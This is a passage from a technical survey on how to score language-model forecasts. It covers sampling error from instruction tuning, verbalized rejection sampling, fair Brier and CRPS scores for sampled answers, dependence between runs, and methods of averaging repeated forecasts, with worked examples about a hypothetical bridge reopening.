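Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to follow requests. In three small open models, instruction tuning raised the average sampling error from 0.19 to 0.34 (Llama 3.1), from 0.20 to 0.45 (Mistral) and from 0.20 to 0.54 (Qwen2.5). In a fourth model, OLMo 2, the error rose at each of three successive training stages, from 0.24 to 0.44 overall. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code but no instruction tuning did no worse than the original. Instruction tuning likely increases the error because it rewards good individual answers, so a model does best by giving its top answer every time.

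The opinion surveys in the same study offer partial evidence that describing a distribution works even when the model doesn't know the subject well. On the 25 of 100 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions still had a smaller error than its pooled answers (0.34 against 0.49).

If forecasts behave in the same way, counting sampled answers may largely measure the model's habits of wording, while stated probabilities draw on more of what it has learned. Prophet Arena tested this more directly by asking five models for a Yes or No ten times per question and using the share of Yes answers as the forecast. This was less accurate than asking for the probability. The test used a subset of only 100 events, but it is stronger evidence than any coin-flip test because it used real forecasting questions.

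There is also evidence against relying on stated probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found that models' stated confidence was less reliable than their token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. That literature mostly concerns whether an answer is correct, which is not quite the same as whether an event will happen, but a stated probability may still be badly wrong.

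### Flipping a biased coin

Xiao and colleagues studied the same gap with coin flips. They gave four models the probability of a 1, from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, and asked each model 100 times for a 0 or a 1 at every step. They added up the differences between the requested and actual shares over all 101 steps. Llama 3.1's total averaged 19.8 over four wordings of the prompt, so it missed the requested share by about 20 percentage points on average. The total was 25.4 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, but 12.5 with the best of the wordings that gave both probabilities. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

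Their remedy, verbalized rejection sampling, adapts a standard statistical method. Suppose the target is a 1 with probability 70%:

1. Ordinary software flips a fair coin to propose a 0 or a 1.
2. The prompt gives the model the target, the odds of the coin and the proposed result, and asks whether to accept it. The model should always accept a 1, and should accept a 0 with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.
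3. If the model rejects the proposal, the software flips again.

Out of 100 flips, about 50 are 1s and 50 are 0s. The model should accept all of the 1s and about 21 of the 0s, so about 50 of the 71 accepted results, or 70%, are 1s.

This reduced Llama's total from 19.8 to 6.1, and in most cases it cut the other models' totals by more than half. The improvement is surprising because the model still has to choose at random whether to accept, but it now does so for only one of the two results, and the coin supplies the rest of the randomness. If the model accepts 0s 33% of the time instead of 43%, the final share of 1s is 75%, so a ten-point error in its choice becomes an error of about five points in the result. The new prompt also helped, since Llama's total still fell to 11.9 when Xiao and colleagues kept the prompt but removed the coin's randomness by always proposing a 1.

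Rejection sampling is useful for simulations and games, which need individual draws. It doesn't improve a forecast, because someone has to supply the probability before sampling can start, and an evaluator who has that probability can score it directly.

### Do newer reasoning models sample better?

Language models mostly can't produce random numbers that follow a requested distribution unless they get help. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard distributions. They asked for 1,000 numbers in separate calls and checked statistically whether the numbers could have come from the right distribution. Ten models failed on all 15. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one answer, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%.

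*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can cause practical problems. The researchers told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never chose one particular server. An attacker who noticed could target that server and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choices were random. The researchers also found signs that instruction tuning, or other training after the first stage, makes the problem worse. When asked for a random digit without reasoning first, the open model Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66% and another 31%. The version from before that training gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%.

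One exception is GPT-5.4, whose answers varied the most among the six models that Jang and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 100. Its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. GPT-5.4 also came fairly close to the 70/30 split, giving its main answer 77% of the time, but it missed badly on some other distributions.

Some reasoning models can also produce their own randomness. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string of characters and then use it to choose an answer, for instance by adding up the character codes and taking a remainder. For a 30/70 choice, this reduced DeepSeek-R1's mismatch from 0.070 to 0.0015, about the same as the 0.0019 that ordinary random-number software achieved. However, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic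 Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that the strings are biased. Of the 95 characters available, Kimi K2.5 used only 29. They therefore have the model write two strings and compare them character by character. If both strings favor the same characters, neither is more likely to have the higher one at a given position, so most of the bias cancels. The method beat both direct requests and single strings in 24 of 25 tests.

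*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models' samples sometimes matched the target distribution more closely than a true random sampler's did. Random samples vary around their target, so an unusually close match suggests that the model arranged the sample to fit, as GPT-4o did with its lists.

In all these experiments except the one on Prophet Arena, the researchers chose the right distribution or could look it up. A reasoning model working on a real forecast may find different evidence in each run. Disagreement between its answers can then be a useful sign that the outcome is uncertain, even if the answer frequencies aren't probabilities.

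### Pressing for a single answer

People often remove the uncertainty from a model's answer by asking for a more specific one. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the Kesterby bridge will reopen in February, with every other month less likely. The user asks it to pick a month, then a week, then a day, and ends up with "28 February". If the last week has a 40% chance given a February reopening, and the 28th has a 25% chance given that week, the probability of the final answer is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 3%.

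At each step, the model can reasonably give its most likely option, but the reply leaves out the probabilities of the others. The next reply starts from that choice, because it is now part of the text the model is continuing. Someone who sees only the last message cannot recover the 30% or the 3%.

Jang and colleagues measured how much information is lost when a model can give only one answer, though they didn't test conversations like this. They asked GPT-4o for examples from an uneven distribution over five options. The error was 0.01 with a list of ten examples, 0.20 with five, 0.30 with two, and 0.50 with one. A user who needs a single date can avoid losing this information by asking for the distribution first and keeping it alongside the date.

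### Writing out scenarios

Another approach is to have the model describe several ways events could unfold, give each a probability, and estimate the chance of the outcome in each. For the bridge, it might give 50% to the parts arriving on time, 35% to a late delivery and 15% to engineers finding new damage. If the chances of a February reopening in those cases are 50%, 10% and 0%, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0, or 28.5%.

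The method exposes the assumptions behind a forecast, so a reader can see which to question. But every number in the calculation is itself a stated probability, and the result will be wrong if the scenarios overlap or leave out something important. Wen and Gui's *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* describes WorldFork, a system that builds branching timelines and tracks the probability it has not yet assigned to an outcome. On 24 past events, a change in how it branched improved its Brier score from 0.282, which is worse than always saying 50%, to 0.214. Averaging its forecasts with the model's direct ones gave 0.205. With so few events, the improvement was not statistically significant, and the model may already have known some of the outcomes.

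### Numerical forecasts in FutureEval

Nearly a third of the questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 FutureEval tournament asked for a number. Bots submitted a whole distribution for each through a programming interface. The winning bot built its cumulative distributions from percentiles, much as in the petrol example, and added spikes where particular values were likely. Another developer's bot drew a smooth curve through the points.

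Spikes can also earn points without any forecasting skill. Metaculus first set up a question on how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month as though any value from 0 to 150 were possible, including 61.4. Some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which produced spikes at those numbers in a graph of the forecast.

Suppose the scoring system divides the range into 200 equal slices and takes the logarithm of the probability in the slice that contains the outcome. There are only 151 whole numbers from 0 to 150, so 49 slices can never contain the outcome. A bot that moves the probability from those slices to the others, creating spikes at the whole numbers, raises its forecast for every possible outcome by a factor of about 200/151, or 1.32. That adds 0.28 to its log score. The bot is right that Airbus can't deliver 0.4 of an aircraft, but the higher score doesn't reflect any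 better knowledge of how many it will deliver. Human forecasters, who draw their distributions on a screen, would have to add the spikes by hand. When Metaculus notices such a question, it converts it to a format that lists only the possible values.

Another rule helps weak bots. For each numerical question, Metaculus expects forecasts to fall within a certain range, and its system rejects any forecast that puts almost no probability there. This prevents enormous negative scores, but it also means that a bot's worst mistakes don't count against it. Suppose a bot scores 5 points on each of nine questions and would have scored −200 on a tenth. Its average would have been −15.5, but if the system rejects the tenth forecast and the bot doesn't send another, its average is 5.

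Metaculus notes that its website also stops people from entering such bad forecasts, so the rule applies to humans and bots alike. But among Metaculus's own bots, those running weaker models were especially likely to send forecasts outside the range, so the published scores probably understate the gap between them and the stronger bots.

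## How should a set of sampled answers be scored?

Weather services have long worked with forecasts that vary from run to run. They run a computer model of the atmosphere many times, changing the starting conditions slightly and adding some randomness to the physics, and treat the results as a sample of what the weather might do. Meteorologists call the set an ensemble and each simulated outcome a member. Ten sampled answers from a language model resemble an ensemble, so an evaluator can use the meteorologists' scores if the runs meet the conditions those scores depend on.

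### Why the usual score rewards overconfidence

The obvious method is to treat the share of runs that name an outcome as a probability and compute its Brier score, but this can reward overconfidence. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) shows this with the smallest possible sample. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1/4 and the forecast is one sampled answer, yes or no. A forecaster who samples honestly says yes at random a quarter of the time. It is wrong if it says yes and the event doesn't happen (1/4 × 3/4) or if it says no and the event does happen (3/4 × 1/4), so its expected Brier score is 3/8. A forecaster who always says no is overconfident, but it is wrong only when the event happens, so its expected score is 1/4, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

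The Brier score is proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. That guarantee applies only when they can report that probability. Here each answer counts as 0% or 100%, so neither forecaster could report 25%.

More runs reduce the problem without removing it. Suppose each run names the outcome with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the true probability is *q*. In *m* runs, the share that name the outcome averages *p* and has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. That variance adds to the expected score:

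expected Brier score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*

The first two terms are the score a forecaster would get by stating *p*. The last is a penalty for sampling noise, which a model can shrink by giving the same answer more often. The best value of *p* is therefore (*mq* − ½)/(*m* − 1) rather than *q*, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. For an event with a true probability of 25%, the best *p* is 0 with two runs, 0.17 with four and 0.21 with eight. With ten runs, a model does best if it never names an outcome that is less than 5% likely.

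For ten honest runs on a 25% event, the penalty is about 0.019, close to the 0.021 by which Turtel and colleagues improved a model's Brier score through training. The CRPS has the same fault. If the outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, Ferro finds that the ordinary CRPS is best when the samples have a standard deviation of only 0.38 for two samples, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight.

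Sampling noise can also make a skilled forecaster look worse than the base rate. Suppose half the events in a test have a 10% chance and half have a 40% chance, and a model knows which are which. If it stated its probabilities, its expected Brier score would be 0.165, against 0.188 for a baseline that always says 25%. If it instead gives four yes-or-no answers per question, sampled at those probabilities, and is scored on the share that are yes, its expected score is 0.206 and it appears to have no skill. It needs at least eight runs to beat the baseline. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, discuss earlier work on this effect in weather forecasts. One remedy in that work is to score the baseline on four random answers drawn at the base rate, which raises its expected score to 0.234.

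### Fair scores

A fair score is a score for a set of samples whose expected value is best when the samples come from the same distribution as the outcome. The expected value here averages over the random draws as well as over the outcomes. For a yes-or-no question where *k* of *m* runs said yes and the outcome *y* is 1 or 0, the fair version of the Brier score is

(*k*/*m* − *y*)² − *k*(*m* − *k*) / (*m*²(*m* − 1))

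The average of the subtracted term is exactly *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*, so it cancels the penalty.

This formula equals the share of pairs of runs in which both were wrong. Two independent runs are both wrong with probability *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), the expected Brier score of a forecaster who states *p* directly.

Suppose four runs are asked whether the Kesterby bridge will reopen by the end of February, and three answer yes. The four runs form six pairs, and the fair score is the fraction of pairs in which both runs are wrong. If the bridge stays closed, three runs are wrong, so both runs are wrong in three of the pairs and the fair score is 3/6. If it reopens, only one run is wrong, so no pair has two wrong runs and the fair score is zero.

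| Runs saying yes (of 4) | Ordinary score if it reopens | Fair score if it reopens | Ordinary score if it doesn't | Fair score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.563 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ferro shows that a fair score must treat three right answers out of four the same as four, because of rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a model answers yes in 1% of its runs. Four runs then have about a 4% chance of including a yes. Under the ordinary score, a single yes adds 0.063 to the penalty when the event doesn't happen, or about 0.0025 on average over all such questions. A yes lowers the penalty only when the event does happen, a combination that occurs about four times in 10,000 questions and reduces the average penalty by less than 0.0002. Unless a single wrong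 yes goes unpenalized, the model scores better by always answering no on rare events.

For a question with several options, the evaluator can add up the fair scores for each option. For a question about a number, the fair CRPS is

(1/*m*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*x<sub>i</sub>* − *y*| − (1/(2*m*(*m* − 1))) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> |*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>j</sub>*|

where the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the sampled numbers. The ordinary CRPS has *m*² in place of *m*(*m* − 1). It averages in each run's zero distance from itself, which makes the samples look closer together than they are.

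Suppose four runs forecast that the bridge will stay closed for 4, 5, 8 and 10 weeks, and it reopens after 6. The answers miss by 2.25 weeks on average, and the average distance between two different runs is 3.5 weeks. The fair CRPS is 2.25 − 3.5/2 = 0.5 weeks, while the ordinary CRPS is 0.94. The fair CRPS can also be computed as an average over the six pairs of runs. Two answers on opposite sides of the outcome contribute 0, and two on the same side contribute the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. Only the pairs (4, 5) and (8, 10) are on the same side, and they contribute 1 and 2 weeks, so the average is 3/6 = 0.5 weeks.

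This leniency toward a lone wrong answer also applies to numbers. If three runs correctly answer six weeks and the fourth answers six hundred, the fair CRPS is still zero. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes an "almost fair" CRPS, which mixes in a little of the ordinary score to penalize the stray answer. This change matters most to developers who train a model on the score, since training on the purely fair version would never correct the fourth answer.

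A fair score corrects only for the number of samples. In the petrol example, ten runs gave prices between $3.95 and $4.10, and the actual price was $4.103. The ordinary CRPS of those ten answers is 7.0 cents and the fair CRPS is 6.7 cents. The answers were too close together, which a correction for sample size can't fix. The correction also doesn't always change a ranking. When Ferro applied it to seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF (the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts) and Météo-France, both scores improved by about 5% and Météo-France stayed ahead.

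### One sampled answer cannot earn a fair score

With a single run there are no pairs, so the fair formulas divide by zero. No other formula would solve this, because Ferro shows that the only fair scores for one sample are trivial.

Suppose an evaluator uses some formula to score a single named month. Given the true probabilities, each month has an expected score. A model that samples its answer has an expected score equal to a weighted average of these, which can't exceed the highest one. Always naming the month with the highest expected score is therefore at least as good as sampling from the true probabilities. The two strategies can tie only if every possible month has the same expected score. For that to hold whatever the true probabilities are, the score can't depend on which month the model names.

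One answer per question can't show whether a model's answers vary in the way the outcomes do. Adding questions doesn't fix the score. Over 1,000 questions about events with a 25% chance, a model that says yes 25% of the time at random makes about 375 mistakes, while a model that always says no makes about 250. Counting the yes answers would reveal the second model's error, but it wouldn't catch a model that said yes to a random quarter of questions regardless of which events were likelier. Ferro and colleagues give a way to estimate from one sample what a larger set would have scored (for an unlimited number of runs, the estimate is half the Brier score). But their method assumes that the forecasts are already perfectly calibrated, which is part of what a test should find out.

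A single answer can still reasonably be scored as a best guess, using accuracy if the prompt asks for the most likely option or squared error if it asks for the mean of a quantity. Those scores don't measure how well the model estimated the uncertainty around its guess. This problem doesn't arise if the model states a probability, because a proper scoring rule can grade an answer such as "25%" from a single run.

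Two sampled answers are enough for a fair score. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses two samples to score a model that generates several tokens at a time without computing their probabilities, which rules out the usual measures of how well a model predicts text. The evaluators draw two continuations, add a point for each one that matches the real text, and subtract a point if they match each other. On average, this gives the Brier score with the sign reversed and a constant added. To check the method, they applied a measure built from this score to ordinary language models during training, where the standard measure was also available. The correlation between the two was −0.966, which indicates close agreement because the standard measure is an error and falls as a model improves. The test covered only text prediction, but the same statistics apply to forecasts of events.

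Two runs per question give a noisy score, though. For honest answers about events with a 25% chance of happening, the evaluator needs about three times as many questions to get the same precision as with stated probabilities.

### Why the log score fails on samples

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and a model names it with 10% probability on each run. There is a 35% chance that none of ten runs names the event. If the event then happens, its answer frequency is 0% and the log score is minus infinity. This is almost certain to occur at least once on a long enough test.

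An evaluator can avoid the zero by adding some made-up answers to the count. Adding one yes and one no to ten runs without a yes gives a probability of 1/12 and a log score of −2.5 if the event happens. Adding half of each gives 1/22 and −3.1, so the score depends on the evaluator's choice as well as on the model. No exact correction exists, because the average of any finite score over *m* runs is a polynomial in *p*, and the logarithm isn't a polynomial.

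For numbers the difficulty is worse, because the samples will rarely include the exact outcome. None of the ten petrol answers was $4.103. According to the scoringrules documentation, the log score then requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution between and beyond the samples. The common choice is to fit a normal curve to the samples, which Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014) analyse in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*. (The Ignorance score is the log score with its sign reversed.) In one case with five samples, the fitted curve scores on average more than 0.5 worse than the distribution the samples came from, which scores about 1.4.

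The log score of a normal curve fitted to the sampled answers has a corrected version that is fair if the answers come from a normal distribution and there are at least four of them. Without the correction, the log score favors answers that are too spread out, because a fitted curve that happens to be too narrow can incur a very large penalty. The uncorrected CRPS favors answers that are too close together, so a developer who tuned a model on small samples could make its answers too spread out or too close together, depending on the score.

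### Comparing systems that ran a different number of times

An event has a true probability of 30%. System A has a 30% chance of predicting it on each run, which matches the true probability, but its developer can afford only four runs. System B has a 45% chance of predicting it on each run and is run 20 times. Lower scores are better, and the expected Brier scores are 0.263 for A and 0.245 for B, so the worse system wins because it ran more often. The expected fair scores are 0.210 for A and 0.233 for B, which puts A ahead.

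Siegert and colleagues found reversals of this kind in ECMWF's forecasts of European summer temperature. Under the uncorrected log score, 29 temperatures drawn from past summers scored better than ten members of the actual forecast. They also deliberately worsened a copy of the forecast by shifting it a quarter of a standard deviation, and more than 20 members of that copy outscored fewer than ten of the original. The corrected score ranked the original higher at every ensemble size.

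*Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports fair scores for this reason. Ferro and colleagues also give a way to estimate what a system would have scored with some other number of runs *M*. From each question's ordinary Brier score, the evaluator subtracts

((*M* − *m*) / (*M*(*m* − 1))) × (*k*/*m*)(1 − *k*/*m*)

For system A this predicts a score of about 0.22 with 20 runs, so the developer can decide whether the extra runs are worth paying for. A cruder alternative is to draw many random subsets from the larger set of answers, each the same size as the smaller set, and average their scores.

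How much this matters depends on the smaller number of runs. The ordinary CRPS adds a penalty of the average distance between two runs' answers divided by 2*m*, where *m* is the number of runs. *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026) uses the ordinary CRPS to compare three methods that drew 800 samples each with one that needs more compute and drew 80. The penalty is 1/1,600 of that distance for the larger sets and 1/160 for the smaller one, which would change only a very close result. With ten runs, the penalty is 1/20 of the distance.

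*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar correction when comparing stated confidence with the share of repeated runs that answered correctly. The noise there is in the measured share, which is the same for every method, so the correction can't change how the methods rank. Correcting for noise in the forecasts themselves can change the ranking.

### Are a language model's runs independent?

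The fair scores above assume that the runs are exchangeable and independent. Runs are exchangeable if their order and labels carry no information. Ten runs of one prompt qualify, but five with an optimistic prompt and five with a pessimistic one don't. Runs are independent if, given the question, one answer tells you nothing about the next. If the answers have a correlation of *c*, the expected fair Brier score becomes

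(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) + *c* *p*(1 − *p*)

and the last term stays the same however many runs the evaluator adds.

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) makes ten separate calls per question to get independent answers. But Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that separate requests can share search snapshots, caches and routes through the provider's system, so an evaluator has to justify assuming that the answers are independent. Zhao points out that 2,000 dependent observations can carry far less information than 2,000 independent trials. With a correlation of 0.01 between every pair, they would carry about as much information as 95 independent trials.

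Shared search results are the most likely cause in forecasting. Suppose a search about the bridge turns up either an optimistic or a pessimistic article, with equal probability and purely by luck. The model says yes in 90% of runs after reading the optimistic article and in 30% after the pessimistic one. The true probability is 60%. If every run makes its own search, the yes answers average 60% and the expected fair score is 0.24, the best possible. If all the runs reuse one search, the expected score is 0.33, because the model's chance of saying yes is 30 points too high or too low for the whole set.

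The 0.33 is correct for a system that searches once and then answers, and the 0.24 for one that searches afresh each time. Weather forecasters also have to choose what to hold fixed. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, explains that ensemble members count as independent only given the observed state of the atmosphere they all start from. An evaluator should therefore let runs share search results only if the system's runs will share them in use.

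Asking for variety causes the opposite problem. If a prompt demands two different answers to a yes-or-no question, one will always be right, and the fair Brier score will be a perfect zero on every question. For numbers, a model could always answer "one week" and "a hundred weeks" and get a fair CRPS of zero whenever the bridge reopened in between. The ordinary CRPS is less vulnerable to this, and would be 24.75 if the bridge reopened after six weeks. Asking for "ten different answers" or removing duplicates from a list causes a milder form of the same problem. If nine runs give February and one gives March, removing the duplicates makes the two months look equally likely.

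Answers that a model lists in one reply depend on one another, even when the prompt doesn't ask for variety. Gu and colleagues found that some lists of supposedly random numbers repeated every ten entries, and that the first entries of different lists didn't follow the requested distribution. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports on two open models that played survey respondents. Requesting ten respondents at once instead of one at a time raised the error in the correlations between survey answers. On one survey, the error rose by 51% for one model and 122% for the other.

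Separate requests often give the wrong frequencies. When Zhao and colleagues asked for uniformly distributed random numbers, the results were about 0.15 from the target distribution on their distance measure with separate requests, but only about 0.01 with lists. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) also found high error in separate requests to a small open model, along with strong dependence between answers in the same list. Separate requests are still the better choice for a fair score, because the score correctly penalizes the model for its own wrong frequencies, whereas dependence makes the score unreliable.

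Roberts shows that a fair score can be misleading when the members of an ensemble depend on one another. He trained two kinds of neural network to correct ECMWF's temperature forecasts for the next six weeks, using the fair CRPS as the training target. One kind corrected each ensemble member alone, and the other adjusted all the members together, so each corrected member depended on the others. With nine members, the joint method scored slightly better, but its spread was about 20% larger than its typical error, when the two should have matched. When it was trained on three members, its spread was 2.8 times its error, and its score was much better still.

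With nine members and average temperature biases removed, the joint method seemed to improve the forecasts from the second week on, but with 100 members it made them worse than the uncorrected forecasts. That test covered only 24 start dates, but a simplified mathematical version of the problem gives the same result. In that version, a perfectly reliable forecast has an expected fair CRPS of 0.564, and a method that couples three members can reach 0.446 by making the spread almost two and a half times too wide. Language model systems in which several agents read each other's answers before giving their own could have the same problem.

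The evaluator can also correct for dependence between runs if their correlation *c* is known and constant. Ferro shows that multiplying the subtracted term in the fair Brier score by 1 + *cm*/(1 − *c*) restores fairness. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.2, that term becomes 3.5 times as large. But the evaluator can't estimate *c* from the same answers without losing fairness, and for some forms of dependence only trivial fair scores exist. It is much easier to make the runs independent.

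### Samples or a finished probability?

Suppose a website runs a model four times on each question and publishes the share of yes answers. Its readers see only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and any noise in those figures affects their decisions. An ordinary Brier score of the published figures includes that noise, whereas a fair score would leave it out and make the figures look more accurate than they are. Siegert and colleagues also distinguish between a forecast derived from an ensemble and the distribution the ensemble came from.

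A fair score suits a developer who tests two models with a few runs each but will use many more runs in the final product. It also suits people who want the samples themselves, such as a planner who tests a budget against each of ten simulated price paths. Some researchers already score numerical forecasts made with language models as ensembles. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026), for example, uses the version of the CRPS that corrects for the number of samples.

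If the model states a probability, an ordinary proper scoring rule is the right choice. Scoring its sampled answers instead could miss information in the stated probability. For example, GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split but always answered A. On events that happen 70% of the time, a model like this would get an expected fair score of 0.30 for its sampled answers and 0.21 for its stated probability, where lower is better.

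## Should one run be scored, or the average of many?

An evaluator who has ten probabilities for one question can score each and average the scores, or average the probabilities and score the result. The second method never gives a worse Brier score and usually gives a better one, so published scores can differ just because evaluators used different methods.

### What averaging removes

Suppose three runs forecast an event at 10%, 30% and 80%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, which average 0.247. The mean forecast is 40%, which scores 0.160. The difference, 0.087, is the variance of the three forecasts, or the average of their squared distances from 40%.

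The same holds for any number of runs. If *K* runs state probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>* with mean *p̄*, and the outcome *y* is 1 or 0, then

(1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*p<sub>k</sub>* − *y*)² = (*p̄* − *y*)² + (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*p<sub>k</sub>* − *p̄*)²

This follows from writing each error *p<sub>k</sub>* − *y* as (*p<sub>k</sub>* − *p̄*) + (*p̄* − *y*) and squaring it. Because *y* is the same for every run, the cross terms add up to a multiple of Σ(*p<sub>k</sub>* − *p̄*), which is zero. The gain from averaging is the same whether or not the event happens. If it had happened, the runs' scores would have averaged 0.447 and their mean forecast would have scored 0.360, again 0.087 better.

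A single run can score better than the mean. In this example the runs at 10% and 30% both did, but if the event had happened, only the run at 80% would have.

If the runs are independent and vary around the model's long-run average with variance σ², the expected score of a single run includes all of σ², while that of a *K*-run mean includes only σ²/*K*. Averaging two runs therefore removes half of this variance, averaging five removes 80%, and averaging ten removes 90%.

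Averaging more runs can't remove the error in their long-run average. Ten runs gave probabilities between 20% and 40% that the Kesterby bridge would reopen in February, with a mean of 30% and a variance of 0.003. If the bridge stays closed all month, the runs score 0.093 on average, and their mean forecast scores 0.090. If all ten runs relied on a repair schedule that the contractor had since abandoned, another thousand runs would probably rely on it too.

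Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a case in which most runs made the same mistake. The question was whether WorldAtlas.com, a geography website, would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One of five runs took into account that the site uses static map images, estimated that such sites take one to three years to update, and gave a probability of 28%. The other four left this out and averaged about 64%. The site didn't show the name in time. The mean of all five forecasts, 57%, has a Brier score of 0.32, slightly better than the average run's score of about 0.36 but far worse than the 0.08 of the run that gave 28%.

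### How much averaging has helped

The developers of the AIA Forecaster collected 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 prediction-market questions and drew random subsets of different sizes. The Brier score improved sharply from one forecast to five but only modestly from five to fifteen, as the σ²/*K* formula predicts. With one forecast per question, the score varied noticeably from draw to draw, even when averaged over all 1,610 questions.

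In a separate test on questions from ForecastBench, averaging ten forecasts instead of using one improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. By the formula, that difference is 90% of σ², so a run typically differed from the long-run average by about 7 percentage points. Averaging more runs, however many, would have improved the score by at most another 0.0005.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found a larger gain with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which they gave web search results. On 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142, which implies a typical spread of about 10 percentage points between runs. Averaging also made the forecasts more consistent with one another. For example, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, but separate forecasts sometimes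 imply this. Averaging ten runs reduced such violations by about half.

Averaging helps less when the runs already agree. Murphy tested an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without a running summary of its evidence and current probability. On prediction-market questions, the typical spread between runs was 9 points without the summary and 3 points with it. Averaging many runs can therefore improve the score by roughly 0.009 without the summary and 0.001 with it. The agent with the summary had less to gain from averaging, but it was also more accurate on these questions.

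### Asking a model to combine the runs

A supervising model could read all ten forecasts and work out which contain mistakes. The AIA Forecaster developers tried three versions of this idea.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads the ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches for evidence on the disagreements | 0.1125 |

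A supervisor that picked one of the forecasts did hardly better than a random choice. A second, which wrote its own forecast without searching, did worse than the plain mean of the forecasts, and the developers found that it gave too much weight to outliers. A third looked up disputed facts, such as the base rate, revised the forecast, and rated its confidence in the revision as high, medium or low. The system used the revision only if confidence was high, and otherwise kept the mean.

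The third supervisor's advantage over the mean is 0.0015, which is too small to be sure of. The single-forecast baseline differed by about as much between the two tests, at 0.1199 in the test of supervisors and 0.1182 in the test of averages. Murphy also tried a supervisor that read the runs' reasoning and could search, but it did worse than the plain mean in preliminary tests.

The reasoning behind forecasts can help improve them. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise forecasts on groups of logically related questions, using GPT-5.1's reasoning on each question. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

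### Mean, median and log-odds

The median ignores how far away the outlying runs are. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. A third option is to convert each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), average those, and convert the result back to a probability. This gives more weight to forecasts near 0% and 100%, because the log-odds scale stretches the extremes.

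The table applies these methods to the runs of 10%, 30% and 80%.

| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if it doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No combination (average of the three scores) | – | 0.247 | 0.447 |
| Mean | 40% | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| Log-odds average | 37% | 0.133 | 0.403 |
| Median or trimmed mean | 30% | 0.090 | 0.490 |

The median does best if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, the median scores 0.490, which is worse than the average run.

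The mean forecast never scores worse than the individual runs do on average. Murphy proves this for the Brier score and the log score, using the fact that each penalty is a convex function of the stated probability, so the penalty at the mean forecast is never more than the average of the runs' penalties. If the event doesn't happen, the three runs in the example have an average log score of −0.69, and their mean forecast has a log score of −0.51.

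Murphy notes that the proof doesn't extend to the Brier score of a log-odds average. For example, if two runs give 1% and 60% and the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.57, but their log-odds average of 11% scores 0.79, which is worse. Under the log score, log-odds averaging does have the same guarantee as the mean, because the log penalty is a convex function of the log-odds as well as of the probability.

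The method of combining runs seems to matter little. In the AIA Forecaster test on ForecastBench questions, the median of ten runs scored 0.1138, the mean 0.1140 and the trimmed mean 0.1142. Murphy saw a small but inconsistent benefit from log-odds averaging on ForecastBench. He also tried pulling the average toward 50% when the runs disagreed, but when he tuned the amount on some questions and tested it on others, the best amount was zero.

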